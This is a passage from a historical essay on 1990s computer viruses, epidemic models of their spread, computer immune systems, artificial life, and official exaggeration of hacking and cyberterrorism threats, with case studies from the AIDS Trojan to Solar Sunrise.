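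Newspapers also can't show how their readers behaved. Casilli describes a moral panic, and the articles he uses are good evidence that journalists and the experts they quoted exaggerated. They don't show whether anyone was frightened, stopped swapping disks or bought protection. Mulvin and McKinney show that the AIDS comparison appeared in a wide range of places, but not that it was the usual way to talk about viruses or that it changed what people did.

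### The AIDS Information disk

In December 1989 a little-known London company posted 26,000 floppy disks (Casilli's figure) to addresses in Europe and Africa. The recipients included attendees of a World Health Organization conference on AIDS, subscribers to the magazine *PC Business World*, banks and hospitals. The disks were labelled as containing information about AIDS. Users answered 38 questions about their lives, and the program then displayed advice such as "Buy condoms today when you leave your office."

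It also secretly installed a second program. After the user had restarted the computer a number of times, this program scrambled the names of the files on the hard disk and displayed a notice that the "software lease" had expired. The user could renew it by sending the PC Cyborg Corporation in Panama $189 for another 365 uses or $389 for the lifetime of the hard disk.

The press called this a virus, but it was a Trojan horse, because it could not copy itself. Whoever sent it had to buy a disk and postage for every copy. Jim Bates, a British programmer, soon wrote two free programs, AIDSOUT to remove the Trojan horse and AIDSCLEAR to recover the files. The Critical Path AIDS Project, an activist group in Philadelphia, warned its members in its newsletter and on its electronic bulletin board.

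The police traced the scheme to Joseph Popp, a Harvard-trained anthropologist who had worked as a consultant to the World Health Organization in Kenya. A baggage check at Amsterdam airport had turned up a rubber stamp with the company's name. Early reports put the losses at £6 million and stressed the danger to hospitals, which Casilli considers exaggerated. After the arrest, newspapers began to portray "Dr Popp" as a rebel against the medical establishment. He said that he had only wanted to educate people about AIDS, and that the money was for research and charities. A British court later found him unfit to stand trial.

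Mulvin and McKinney note that many people regard the disk as the first ransomware, software that locks up a victim's files and demands payment. In hindsight, the disk was a better guide to the future than the hospital stories. Popp's program harmed people by making them pay for their own data, which could work only if the victims were alive and their computers still ran.

### Michelangelo

In early 1991 somebody in New Zealand found a boot-sector virus that did nothing unusual unless an infected PC started up on 6 March, when it wrote random data over parts of the hard disk. One of the first people to analyse it noticed that this was Michelangelo's birthday, and the virus became known as Michelangelo.

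The virus was set to strike on a known date, so anyone could check the forecasts afterwards. According to Stanford University's *The Social Impact of Viruses*, John McAfee, whose company sold anti-virus software, predicted that between 50,000 and five million computers might be infected. The same source puts the number actually affected at about 20,000, less than half of his lowest figure. Even that may be too high. *Computer Viruses: A Global Perspective* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) reported that in most places it was hard to find a single verified case of lost data. White, Kephart and Chess worked at IBM, which also sold anti-virus software, so they had no commercial reason to play down the danger.

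Five million infections with Michelangelo, a fairly rare virus, were never plausible. The checks people ran on their PCs before 6 March served as a rough survey, and they found Stoned about three times as often as Michelangelo. IBM had already estimated that ordinary hardware faults would destroy about as many hard disks on 6 March as the virus would. Two years later, Kephart put the number of computers that had *ever* caught any virus at several hundred thousand, or perhaps over a million. McAfee's defenders could still reply that the warning worked, because in the two weeks before 6 March people queued around the block for anti-virus software, some shops sold out, and a great many PCs got their first check.

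The scare is also much better evidence of public behaviour than a collection of articles. IBM's records show that reports of all kinds of viruses peaked sharply before 6 March and dipped for some months afterwards, because people had already found infections that they would otherwise have found later. The coverage clearly moved people to act, but they were probably responding to the date and the threat to their files rather than to any likeness to AIDS.

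The newspapers made another large error that spring when they reported a survey by the research firm Dataquest. *The New York Times* said that 63 per cent of 600,000 PC users had experienced a virus. The figure was actually 63 per cent of the organisations surveyed, some of which owned thousands of PCs. In *How Prevalent are Computer Viruses?*, Kephart and White calculated that Dataquest's results for 1990 were consistent with 0.42 incidents per thousand PCs over the year. At that rate, an organisation with 100 PCs had about a 4 per cent chance of at least one incident, and one with 10,000 PCs had a 98.5 per cent chance, although each PC was equally safe. They calculated that the public was hearing of a problem about a thousand times worse than the real one.

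In 1990, Lance Hoffman, a computer scientist at George Washington University, asked for a sense of proportion about viruses. In remarks collected by Elon University, he pointed out that terrorists killing hostages has a greater psychological effect than the same number of road deaths. He thought that someone who lost a disk to a virus might likewise be angrier than someone who lost a day's work to a power cut.

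### The mathematics of an epidemic

Kephart and White also took the comparison with disease literally and turned it into a model, which they first published in 1991. A computer in the model is either healthy or infected. An infected computer passes the virus to others at an average rate *b*, and its owner finds and removes the virus at an average rate *d*. A cleaned computer can catch it again. If *i* is the share of computers infected, and every computer is equally likely to be in contact with every other, then:

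di/dt = b·i·(1 − i) − d·i

The first term counts new infections. It includes the factor (1 − *i*) because a virus gains nothing when it reaches a computer that already has it. The last term counts cures. The share stops changing when the two are equal, which happens at *i* = 0 or at

i = 1 − d/b

This second value is above zero only if *b* is greater than *d*. If *b* is smaller, the virus dies out. The ratio *b*/*d* is the average number of computers that one infected machine would infect before somebody cleaned it, if all the others were healthy. The threshold at *b* = *d* is therefore one new copy per existing copy, as in a chain reaction. The model also predicts where the growth will end.

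Suppose one of 100 computers is infected, that an infected computer tries to infect another every ten days, and that its owner takes fifty days to notice and clean it. Then *b* is 0.1 a day, *d* is 0.02 a day, and the lasting share of infected computers is 1 − 0.02/0.1, or 80 per cent. With 80 computers infected, the virus makes eight attempts a day, of which 1.6 reach one of the 20 healthy machines, and owners clean 1.6 machines a day. If owners took twenty-five days, the share would settle at 60 per cent. If they took nine, *d* would exceed *b* and the virus would disappear. Owners can therefore get rid of a virus without catching every infection, as long as they clean a machine, on average, in slightly less time than it takes to try to infect another.

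### What IBM measured

From about 1990 IBM recorded every virus incident among several hundred thousand PCs, mostly in large American companies. In the last quarter of 1991 about one PC in a thousand caught a virus from outside. At least four-fifths of the many hundreds of viruses in IBM's collection had never appeared in an incident among these PCs. The successful viruses usually became more common at a roughly steady rate for about a year and then levelled off.

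These results counted against forecasts of explosive growth. Peter Tippett, who ran an anti-virus company called Certus, expected each virus to multiply exponentially until it had infected about a fifth of all computers. Certus found that the virus problem was doubling every 1.8 months in the year to June 1990. Soon afterwards estimates of the doubling time were between four and five months, and IBM's data for 1991 gave twelve months. Because the doubling time kept getting longer, the growth wasn't exponential. Kephart and White showed that a curve fitted to three quarters of 1990 would have predicted a ninefold rise in incidents by the end of 1991, but the actual rise was two and a half times. Solomon, in *Epidemiology and Computer Viruses*, complained that some forecasters had fitted their curves to only two points, one of them an arbitrary date on which a single copy of a single virus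 was supposed to have existed.

In 1994 Kephart himself fitted an exponential curve to the number of different viruses, then about 2,000, and projected ten million by January 2000, though he advised readers to be very sceptical. A year later he and his colleagues reported that the number of new viruses per day was rising only linearly, and in 1997 they put the total at a little over 10,000.

The measurements also fit the simple model poorly. For a virus to level off at one infected computer in a thousand, 1 − *d*/*b* has to equal 0.001, so *b* must exceed *d* by about a tenth of one per cent. One virus might have rates that close by chance, but many viruses were persisting at very low levels. According to the formula, nearly all of them should have either vanished or infected a large part of the world's PCs.

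IBM's researchers decided that the model's main mistake was to assume that every computer was in contact with every other. People shared disks with a few colleagues, who mostly shared with one another, so a virus soon ran out of new machines to infect. When the researchers simulated such cliques, growth slowed to roughly the observed rate, but the level at which infections plateaued, though lower, was still too high. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, suggested that figures were also low in well-run companies because anyone who found an infected machine would check its neighbours too, a response they called a "kill signal".

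Kephart hoped that the comparison would help medicine in return. In a passage quoted by eWeek, he remarked that "in this heyday of HIV" educators warned daily against promiscuity, yet until recently nobody had studied mathematically how a disease's spread depends on the detailed network of contacts. This was a slight exaggeration, because in 1984 the mathematicians Herbert Hethcote and James Yorke had modelled a population divided into groups with different contacts, as Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues mention in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks*. Chakrabarti and colleagues also found that the old epidemic threshold fails on networks where a few computers have very many connections, because these keep catching the virus and passing it on. Serazzi and Zanero, in *Computer Virus Propagation Models*, add that the Internet arguably ended the small, separate circles that had slowed viruses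 down.

Changes in hardware and operating systems mostly decided whether individual viruses spread or died out. Brain infected only floppy disks, and it nearly died out once people started their PCs from hard disks. Stoned could copy itself only to disks in a PC's first drive, and since it had begun on 5.25-inch disks, it declined as manufacturers changed that drive to the 3.5-inch size. Jerusalem and other file viruses usually stopped Windows 3.1 from running, so users had to remove them even if they didn't know what was wrong. Boot-sector viruses did not stop it from running, and by 1995 they caused nearly 90 per cent of incidents. Windows 95 then blocked most of them, and viruses that infect word-processor documents took their place. IBM's researchers admitted, with some regret, that anti-virus software had made little difference worldwide.

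It did help inside companies that combined it with a central office for reports, like the one CERT was meant to be for the Internet. The average incident affected 3.4 PCs when IBM introduced this arrangement and 1.6 by 1991. Over the same period, the share of infected machines that were part of outbreaks of more than five PCs fell from 59 to 19 per cent. In *Computers and epidemiology*, Kephart, White and Chess (1993) therefore told engineers that viruses were much rarer than many people claimed and that organisations could contain them.

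### Immune systems for computers

The same researchers were more worried about the future. In the early 1990s an expert had to analyse each new virus by hand, choose a "signature" of perhaps 16 to 32 bytes to identify it, and send this to customers in an update, typically once a month. Kephart, in *A Biologically Inspired Immune System for Computers*, pointed out that the worm of 1988 had crossed the Internet in less than a day. He argued that computers would need immune systems like those that let people fight off each new cold without waiting for a government laboratory to find a cure.

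Stephanie Forrest, a computer scientist at the University of New Mexico, and Alan Perelson, an immunologist, copied the way the body trains its T cells. The body makes these cells with random receptors and destroys those that react to its own tissue, so any cell that later reacts to something has probably met an intruder. Forrest, Perelson and colleagues (1994), in *Self-Nonself Discrimination in a Computer*, did this with strings of ones and zeros. In a small example, the data to protect are 1011, 0111, 0011 and 0000, and two strings "match" if they agree in at least two neighbouring positions. The computer generates random strings and compares them with the data:

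- 1000 and 1100 both match 0000, so the computer discards them.
- 1101 matches none of the four, so the computer keeps it as a detector.

If a virus later changes 0000 to 1100, the detector 1101 matches the new string in the first three positions and signals a change, even if nobody has seen the virus before.

In a test on 128 random strings of 32 bits each, 46 detectors caught a single random change 84.3 per cent of the time. The number of detectors does not have to grow with the amount of data, but making them takes a lot of computation. The computer had to try nearly 35,000 random strings to find those 46, and under a fixed matching rule the number of attempts grows exponentially with the data. To address this, Forrest proposed giving each computer a few detectors of its own. If ten computers each independently miss a change half the time, all ten miss it about once in a thousand times.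 An attacker who got past one computer's detectors would still have to get past those on the others.

The method cannot detect deletions, and it works only on data that rarely change. Forrest and colleagues acknowledged that they had not yet shown it to be practical. Somayaji writes in *Learning from the Immune System* that it was nevertheless the first attempt to apply specific models of the human immune system to a computer, and that it led to much further research.

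Kephart thought that the difference between self and non-self was the wrong one for a PC. A body can reject nearly everything foreign at little cost, but computer owners install new programs all the time. A false alarm might make them erase good software or stop using protection altogether, and so do more harm than a virus. Bodies can also afford to kill infected cells, whereas a user may have only one copy of a document. His system therefore looked for signs of harm as well as signs of change:

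1. A monitoring program on each PC watches for suspicious changes and sends a copy of any suspect program to a central computer.
2. An isolated test machine runs the suspect alongside "decoy" programs, which it opens, copies and alters to tempt a virus into infecting them.
3. If a decoy becomes infected, other software compares it with the original, extracts a signature and works out how to remove the virus.
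4. The central computer sends this remedy to the first PC and to its neighbours on the network.

Kephart and colleagues reported in 1997 that their prototype usually completed the analysis in under five minutes. *Biologically Inspired Defenses Against Computer Viruses* (Kephart, 1995) reports that IBM had already added a related invention, a neural network that learned to tell infected programs from clean ones, to its commercial product. The language of disease was useful here because it led researchers to defences that nobody had tried, whereas the language of war had mostly drawn attention to enemies.

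### Artificial life and Tierra

Other researchers wanted to create living programs. Koh and Ling (2023), in *On the Liveliness of Artificial Life*, trace the name "artificial life" to Christopher Langton, an American computer scientist who coined it in 1986. The following year he held the field's first workshop at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory. Langton thought of life as a pattern of organisation that could exist in materials other than carbon, and he proposed to study it by building it. Researchers would give many small parts simple rules, without central control, and see whether lifelike behaviour appeared. He had already designed a loop that copied itself on a grid and took up fewer than a hundred squares, compared with some 200,000 for von Neumann's machine. The loop was smaller because it only had to copy itself, while von Neumann wanted a machine that could build anything.

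Langton, who was at Los Alamos and aware of its role in building the atomic bomb, wrote in 1989 that humanity had gained the power to extinguish life on Earth by the middle of the twentieth century and would be able to create it by the middle of the twenty-first. He thought it was hard to say which was the heavier responsibility. Langton meant this as a warning, whereas von Neumann had put self-copying machines and the bomb side by side without intending one.

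Tierra was the field's best-known creation. Thomas Ray, an ecologist who studied rainforests, wrote it around 1990 at the University of Delaware, where Brain had appeared three years before. Ray placed a single program of 80 instructions in a block of memory. The program measured its own length, reserved free space, copied itself there one instruction at a time and set the copy running. Tierra occasionally altered an instruction at random. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

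Ray wrote only the first program, but others soon evolved from it. Some had shrunk to 45 instructions by losing their copying code, and reproduced by running a neighbour's. These parasites thrived until resistant hosts appeared. Later programs caused a parasite that ran their code to copy them instead of itself. Barricelli had seen parasitism among his numbers in the 1950s, but Ray's creatures were real programs, and they had evolved strategies that Ray had not written.

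Ray ran all this inside a simulated computer for two reasons. The first was that a random change to an ordinary processor's machine code almost always produces a program that crashes. Ray invented a simpler code with only 32 instructions, in which programs found one another by matching short patterns instead of by exact addresses, so that more random changes would leave a working program. The second reason was safety. No real processor could run Ray's code directly, so his creatures, like the programs in Core War, could not escape. Ray argued that people should treat freely evolving programs as potentially dangerous and keep them confined until they understood them better.

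One of the two reasons partly weakens the other, because if evolution needs a machine specially designed to tolerate mutations, a virus on an ordinary PC is unlikely to evolve by chance into something worse. Ray's precaution took little effort, though, and resembled what the biologists at Asilomar had agreed to do with engineered bacteria.

### Are viruses alive, and could they be useful?

Kephart called computer viruses the first and only form of artificial life to have had a measurable effect on society. Eugene Spafford, who had analysed the Morris worm, doubted that they were alive. In *Computer Viruses as Artificial Life*, Spafford (1994) tested them against nine properties that other researchers had proposed as marks of life. Viruses have several of these properties, since they store a description of themselves, respond to their surroundings and stop working if cut into pieces. But they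 have no metabolism, because a computer uses the same power whichever program it runs, and the computer does the copying, not the virus. Viruses do not evolve either. A programmer wrote the DenZuk virus to find and overwrite another virus, Brain, so this apparent predation was designed rather than evolved.

The argument about copying seems too strong, because a biological virus also leaves the copying to its host. Koh and Ling use that similarity to argue that computer viruses are alive, and they count Spafford as a supporter, although he concluded the opposite. Spafford accepted that changing the definition of life could include or exclude viruses. He was right about evolution, the property that matters most to anyone worried about the danger. People had made every important improvement in PC viruses, so the viruses' number and sophistication depended on how many people chose to write them.

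Cohen, who had formally defined the computer virus in the 1980s, disagreed with Spafford more sharply about whether viruses could be useful. He had long argued that a virus didn't have to be harmful, and many years later he told BBVA OpenMind that "benevolent" viruses could maintain and update computers. He said reproducing programs still had "enormous potential, largely unrealized".

Spafford considered a good virus a contradiction in terms. Viruses run without the owner's consent, nobody can recall them, and even those meant to be harmless do damage because their authors cannot foresee every machine they will reach. The Form virus supports his view. Its author apparently meant it only to make the keys click on one day a month, but it also overwrote a part of the disk that older PCs left unused but newer ones needed.

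Spafford went further and compared experiments with computer viruses to experiments with smallpox or anthrax. Both microbes are biological weapons, so a leading security researcher was now openly making, in a scientific journal, the comparison that Dembart had made for magazine readers ten years before. Spafford was concerned with containment, because a researcher might accidentally release a virus that nobody could recall. But smallpox killed hundreds of millions of people in the twentieth century, and no computer virus was known to have killed anyone. Readers who remembered the comparison but not the reason for it would have greatly overestimated the danger.

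Cohen and Spafford agreed more on practical matters than their language suggests. The compression virus that Cohen described in the 1980s would have asked permission before changing a program. Spafford saw possible value in Harold Thimbleby's "liveware", self-spreading software that announces itself and asks the user before it acts. Kephart's immune system also relied on replication, passing remedies from one machine to the next, but only among computers whose owners had chosen to install it.

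## 1990 to 2000: hackers as terrorists

On 15 January 1990 AT&T's long-distance telephone network broke down for about nine hours, and some seventy million American calls failed. Many people suspected hackers, but the cause was a mistake in the company's software. Whenever a switch recovered from a minor fault, it sent messages to its neighbours, and two messages in quick succession could make a neighbour shut down, recover and send messages of its own, so the breakdown spread across the country much as a worm would have.

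By early 1990 the Secret Service, which investigates computer fraud as well as guarding the president, was pursuing young people who broke into telephone companies' computers. On 1 March its agents raided Steve Jackson Games, a publisher in Austin, Texas, and seized computers and the draft of a role-playing game about futuristic hackers, which one agent called a manual for computer crime. In early May, in Operation Sundevil, about 150 agents searched homes and offices in a dozen or so cities and seized some forty computers and 23,000 floppy disks, but they arrested hardly anyone. Most of the suspected crimes involved stolen credit-card numbers and telephone codes rather than sabotage.

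The case that sounded most dangerous was against Craig Neidorf, a student who co-edited a hackers' newsletter called *Phrack*. He had published part of a telephone company's document about the 911 emergency service, which the company valued at $79,449. In July 1990 prosecutors dropped the charges mid-trial, after the defence showed that anyone could order much the same information for $13. The document described how the company administered the service and contained no program that could disable it.

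This did little to improve Neidorf's image. *Media, Fear and the Hyperreal* (Conway, 2008) describes his appearance the next year on the television talk show *Geraldo*, whose host kept calling him the "Mad Hacker". A prosecutor on the programme said that hackers who claim to expose weak security were like campus rapists. When the host asked for a worst case, the prosecutor described a country without communications, where nothing moved and patients went without medicine. In a 1991 interview collected by Elon University, Bruce Sterling, a novelist who wrote a history of the raids, suggested that such talk arose because people were mostly afraid of computers and the hacker put a human face on the threat.

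### Kevin Mitnick's telephone

For much of the decade the public face of hacking was Kevin Mitnick, a Californian who had been getting into telephone and computer companies' systems since his teens, often by tricking employees into helping him. A prosecutor on *Geraldo* called him "a real electronic Hannibal Lecter", after the fictional cannibal, and complained that he had got off lightly.

The FBI arrested Mitnick in 1988. According to a story that Conway repeats from an earlier article, the judge at his arraignment denied him a telephone as well as a computer, believing that he could set off a nuclear attack with a telephone. In Mitnick's version, a prosecutor told the judge that Mitnick could launch missiles by whistling into a receiver. The first account is second-hand and the second comes from an interested party, so it is hard to know what the judge believed. A court could also have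 had an ordinary reason to restrict Mitnick's calls, since he committed his crimes by telephone.

The feat was impossible because missile crews still had to turn their keys by hand. The story evidently came from the plot of *WarGames*, with the computer left out. Mitnick copied companies' software and cost them money, and he spent about five years in custody after a second arrest in 1995, but he isn't known to have tried to hurt anyone.

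### "An electronic Pearl Harbor"

Computer scientists meanwhile made a more careful case. After the Morris worm, DARPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, to study computer security. The council's report, *Computers at Risk* (1991), warned that tomorrow's terrorist "may be able to do more damage with a keyboard than with a bomb". Later speakers often quoted this sentence but overlooked the qualifiers "tomorrow" and "may". The committee's proposals were mostly undramatic, such as more research and common security standards that buyers could demand. It also wanted a central record of break-ins, because nobody had the data to say how large the problem was. An appendix, *Emergency Response Teams*, describes CERT and two similar teams and notes that none had yet faced an emergency as large as the worm.

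In June 1991 Winn Schwartau, a security consultant, testified to Congress that government and business computers were so poorly protected that they amounted to an "electronic Pearl Harbor" waiting to happen. Conway credits him with the first use of the term. The phrase compares a failure of computers to the Japanese attack of December 1941, which killed about 2,400 Americans and brought the United States into the war. It also likens anyone who doubts the warning to the officials who failed to see that attack coming.

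Conway objects that the comparison suggests a sudden crippling blow without explaining how one would work. Schwartau's later writing supports her objection. In a scenario quoted by the British magazine *Prospect*, a foreign state shuts down the power grid of the north-eastern United States for three weeks and hundreds of people die, but Schwartau does not explain how the attackers do this or why repairs take so long. *Prospect* also points out that he ran a security company, so he stood to gain if readers believed him.

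Conway found the phrase and its variants 105 times in the world's major newspapers between 1994 and 2004 and calls this frequency startling, though about ten times a year seems rather modest. It mattered more that senators, generals and the Pentagon's advisers were soon using the phrase too.

Officials had little hard information about the threat. When Congress demanded an estimate of the danger to the country's information systems within 120 days, the director of central intelligence had to ask for more time, according to *1996 Congressional Hearings* (1996). The Pentagon relied partly on war games. In the first half of 1995, the RAND Corporation had senior officials and executives respond to an imaginary conflict in the year 2000, in which cash machines in Georgia credited and debited customers at random, a hidden program sent a freight train into the path of a passenger train, and Cairo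 lost its electricity. The players learned that they had no reliable way to tell an attack from an accident, a problem NORAD had faced earlier. But RAND's scenario assumed that the attacks would succeed, so the exercise could not test that assumption.

### Two young men at Rome Laboratory

The best-documented real attack was on Rome Laboratory, an Air Force research centre in New York State. On 28 March 1994 its staff found a "sniffer" (a program that secretly records passwords as they cross a network) on one of their systems. GAO's *Information Security* (1996) counts more than 150 intrusions there that March and April. The intruders hid their location by going through telephone switches in South America and commercial computers on both US coasts, and the Air Force did not notice them for at least three days.

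The intruders controlled Rome Laboratory's support systems for several days and copied research on air tasking orders, the messages that give pilots their targets and tactics in wartime. Posing as a trusted user from Rome, they also got into NASA's Goddard centre, an Air Force base in Ohio and several contractors' systems. The Air Force estimated the cost to Rome alone at over $500,000, including investigation, repairs and researchers' lost time. Some officials told GAO that one of the intruders might have been working for a foreign country, or might have meant to plant code that would make a weapon fail years later.

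George Smith, who edited a computer virus newsletter, tells the rest in *An Electronic Pearl Harbor* (Issues in Science and Technology, 1998). An informer on the Internet led investigators to Richard Pryce, a 16-year-old in Britain who called himself Datastream Cowboy. When his partner, Matthew Bevan, copied NASA data to a computer in Latvia, the Air Force feared an eastern European spy, but the pair were only using Latvia as an intermediate stop. British police arrested Pryce on 12 May 1994, and he later pleaded guilty to minor charges and paid a £1,200 fine. Police arrested Bevan in 1996, but prosecutors dropped his case the following year.

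Smith's description of the two as "time-wasting petty nuisances" understates how poor the Air Force's security was. A foreign spy could have taken the same research by the same route, and would probably have been harder to detect. The Air Force admitted in its own report that "we have only the intruders to thank" for the lack of lasting damage. Still, the harm was espionage at worst. The officials who imagined sabotaged weapons and dead pilots were describing what someone else might do, much as people had reasoned from the Morris worm to a destructive one.

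### How 500 reports became 250,000 attacks

GAO's report on Rome also introduced a number that officials and newspapers repeated for years: the Pentagon might have suffered 250,000 computer attacks in 1995. Nobody had counted them. In the Department of Defense's *DoD News Briefing* (1998) of 23 April, Kenneth Bacon, the Pentagon's spokesman, explained how the Defense Information Systems Agency had arrived at the figure. It had received about 500 reports of incidents that year and believed that only 0.2 per cent of attempts were ever reported, or one in 500:

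500 reports ÷ 0.002 = 500 × 500 = 250,000 attempts

The result depends on the 0.2 per cent reporting rate. If the rate were 1 per cent, the same 500 reports would imply only 50,000 attempts. Bacon did not know whether "reported" also meant "detected", and he said the incidents included viruses.

The agency's own tests suggest a different reporting rate. From 1992 its staff made 38,000 trial attacks on military computers and got in 65 per cent of the time, or about 24,700 times. The targets noticed 988 of these break-ins and reported 267. That is one report for every 142 attacks. GAO's report rounds this to one in 150 in the body but gives one in 500 in the summary. At one report per 142 attacks, the exact 1995 total of 559 reports implies about 79,000 attacks, less than a third of the famous figure. Even this estimate assumes that real intruders were as hard to spot as the agency's specialists.

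Kevin Ziese, who had led the investigation at Rome, called the estimate of 250,000 attacks bogus, saying that it included users' honest mistakes and harmless queries to the finger program. The Associated Press multiplied the estimate by the 65 per cent success rate from the agency's tests and reported that hackers got into Pentagon computers more than 160,000 times a year. This wrongly applied the success rate of the Pentagon's own experts to a guess about the number of attacks by outsiders. GAO had encouraged the mistake by writing that attacks succeeded 65 per cent of the time without immediately explaining whose attacks it meant.

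At the end of 1998 the Pentagon installed equipment to monitor attacks on its networks. During 1999 it detected 22,144 attempts of all kinds, according to HeraldNet's *Defense gets e-attacked*. About 600 caused damage or a temporary shutdown, and roughly 200 were break-ins by hackers, all to unclassified systems. The equipment must have missed some intruders, particularly the most skilled, but the total was less than a tenth of the 250,000 attacks supposed for 1995, when the Internet was much smaller. Nextgov's *The Hacker Equation* (2000) notes that Major General John Campbell, who commanded the defence of the Pentagon's networks, was still using the 250,000 figure in early 1999.

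### What Eligible Receiver attacked

In June 1997 the Joint Chiefs of Staff ran an exercise called Eligible Receiver, which gave officials much stronger evidence, at least about the military's own computers. About 35 people, whom Martelle (2018), in *Eligible Receiver 97*, identifies as an NSA team, played hackers working for North Korea, Iran and Cuba. They had three months to prepare. They used ordinary computers from shops, and software that they wrote themselves or downloaded from hackers' websites. The exercise had three parts, and declassified documents show how real each was:

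| Target | What the attackers did | How real it was |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power and 911 telephone lines in American cities | Planned attacks from public information | Simulated, though based on weaknesses that the planners thought real |
| Military computer networks | Broke in, changed and removed data, interrupted e-mail and telephones | Real, on unclassified systems |
| A ship and two satellite tracking stations | Hijacked the ship and took hostages | Role-playing and written scenarios |

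The team did succeed against the military. In FRONTLINE's interview *john hamre* (2003), Hamre, who was deputy secretary of defense from 1997, recalled that messages from the attackers appeared on officers' own machines. For the first three days the defenders didn't believe they were under attack. Only 0.1 per cent of the team's attempts succeeded, but full control of one machine could give access to a network. The Pentagon had 2.1 million computers, so at that rate one attempt on each would have given the attackers about 2,100 ways in. The team's targeting officer said it had used only about 30 per cent of what it had ready.

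Briefing slides for *Exercise ELIGIBLE RECEIVER 97* label the whole power grid phase "simulated". The imaginary attackers entered through SCADA ("supervisory control and data acquisition") systems, which companies use to operate switches, valves and pumps remotely. An NSA specialist later said that for the attack on the 911 lines, the team wrote an e-mail claiming that the service had a problem, hoping that everyone who read it would call to check. Smith found this naive, since many Americans had no e-mail in 1997, those who did were used to hoaxes, and television would have been the first to report a real failure.

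Hamre did not always make the difference clear. According to *Designing Digital Defenses* (1998), he told a NATO workshop in Vienna in June 1998 that the team had not taken down the country's power system "but they could have done it". The next month, in his *DoD Speech to Fortune 500 Chief Information Officers Forum* (1998), he told executives that the Pentagon had made the team "prove that they knew how to do it", but the Pentagon never published the proof. Bacon was more careful. In another *DoD News Briefing* (1998), in April, he told reporters that he would rather not make "apocalyptic statements" about the grid. The Los Angeles Times' *In Theory, Reality, U.S. Open to Cyber-Attack* reported that the team had secretly penetrated the computers that controlled electricity in Los Angeles, Washington and other cities.

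By 2003 Hamre himself guessed that the team had only "laid out a theoretical argument" about the power grid. A good theoretical argument is useful because engineers can look for the weakness it describes. But the exercise did not test whether attackers could get from the Internet to the controls, understand the equipment there, or keep the operators from taking over by hand, and they would have had to do all three to cause a long blackout.

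### Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, while American forces were gathering in the Persian Gulf for possible strikes on Iraq, somebody began systematically breaking into military computers. The intruders looked for machines with a well-known flaw in Solaris, Sun Microsystems' version of Unix. They used the flaw to get in, installed a program to collect data, and came back later for the data. They often attacked the servers that translate computer names into network addresses. The attacks came through universities and the United Arab Emirates, a Gulf state.

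The Pentagon named the incident Solar Sunrise. In its worst-case interpretation, Iraq was preparing a coordinated attack on the systems that moved American troops and supplies, many of which depended on unclassified networks. On 25 February, in a third *DoD News Briefing* (1998), Hamre called the episode a "serious wake-up call" but said that he saw no evidence of a tie to Iraq, that nobody had entered classified systems, and that he knew of no permanent damage.

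The next day the FBI served warrants on two 16-year-old boys in California. In March Israeli police arrested a hacker known as the Analyzer, who may have taught them. *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers* (Kozaryn, 1998) quotes one boy's explanation: "It's the power, dude." Ziese called them "ankle-biters".

Officials concluded that if two boys could do this, a hostile state could do far more. This is a fair inference about access, because the boys had used a known flaw that the Pentagon should already have repaired. Their success is weaker evidence about how much damage a state could do. Hamre's own examples were of confusion, with a hacker changing every tenth number in the Pentagon's telephone directory, or false data making officers stop trusting their screens. Such confusion could lead to deaths in a war, but it would do so by hindering an army that was already fighting.

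### "Tools of terror"

In his Vienna speech on 22 June 1998, Hamre put computer attacks in the same category as nuclear weapons. *Future Perils Call for Allied Effort* (Kozaryn, 1998) reports that he warned of enemies who could not face NATO on the battlefield and would look for its weak points instead. Their new "tools of terror" included chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on vital information systems. He said that "the threat from these weapons of mass destruction and terrorism" was real and increasing. Few listeners would have considered whether he meant a cyberattack to count as a weapon of mass destruction or only as terrorism, and his wording leaves some doubt.

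He made the same connection more briefly on 4 July, at George Washington's home in Virginia. John Young, who ran a website of government documents, posted the speech to a mailing list of privacy campaigners. In the post, *Bye Homeland Liberty* (1998), he remarked that the speech's only mention of cyber warfare came "hooked to chemical and biological dangers". Congressman Curt Weldon of Pennsylvania went further. Conway reports that in 1999 he told a conference on information warfare that cyberterrorism was a more serious threat than missiles or weapons of mass destruction.

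The comparison with germ warfare was by then fourteen years old, but Dembart had used it to explain how computer viruses spread, and Spafford to argue for containing them. Hamre was grouping threats by who might use them. Nerve gas, anthrax and hacking do belong together on that basis, since each offered a weak enemy a way to hurt a strong one at home. However, the United Nations' 1948 definition of weapons of mass destruction depends on destructive effect, and no known computer attack had been nearly as destructive as an atomic bomb.

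The Pentagon separated the two kinds of threat more in its organisation and budget than Hamre did in his language. Its new threat reduction agency dealt with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and Hamre described a separate $5 billion programme for chemical and biological protection and stopping the spread of such weapons. Computer security had its own plan, costing $3.6 billion over several years. The Department of Defense (1998) also toned down its language that December, when Bacon told reporters that cyberterrorism could be "much less hyperbolic" than an electronic Pearl Harbor.

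### Cities and cinders

Smith replied to the Pentagon that autumn. He wrote that viruses and hackers' software "can't reduce cities to cinders", and that classing them with nuclear weapons and nerve gas implied that the countless American teenagers who offered such programs on the Web were terrorists.

He also argued that a virus makes a poor weapon even for a modest purpose. Its author cannot foresee every system it will reach, and most viruses contain errors. One that does spread will infect friends as readily as enemies, since armies everywhere buy the same commercial software, and anti-virus companies will soon have a remedy. To target one particular system, the attacker needs detailed knowledge from an insider, who could destroy the machine with a hammer instead.

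Smith showed, with some glee, that much of the official alarm rested on poor information. In December 1996 the FBI's magazine for police officers had warned of a virus named Clinton, which removed itself when it could not decide what to infect. The warning came from a computer magazine's April Fool's column. A government commission on secrecy had repeated a hoax about an e-mail called Penpal Greetings, which supposedly destroyed a reader's data and forwarded itself to every address in the reader's in-box. Smith explained that a plain text message could not do this.

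He was right about plain text, but in March 1999, only months after his article, the Melissa virus began spreading in an attached document that mailed itself to people in its victims' address books. His argument about variety was also weaker than it looked, because so many offices now ran the same Microsoft programs. The Morris worm had spread even though it could infect only two types of computer. Companies lost a lot of working time to Melissa, but it did not destroy any cities.

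The officials' best answer was that the country had come to depend on computers. Hamre told the executives in July 1998 that it was "wide open to attack electronically" because companies had spent twenty years using computers to save money. They ran power lines, pipelines and irrigation through SCADA systems, and were moving these systems from private lines onto networks built on Internet technology, which had been designed for research and not for security. The Pentagon now sent 95 per cent of its communications over commercial networks. On this view, a program that could disable the machines a city needed to function was a serious threat, even if it could not burn the city.

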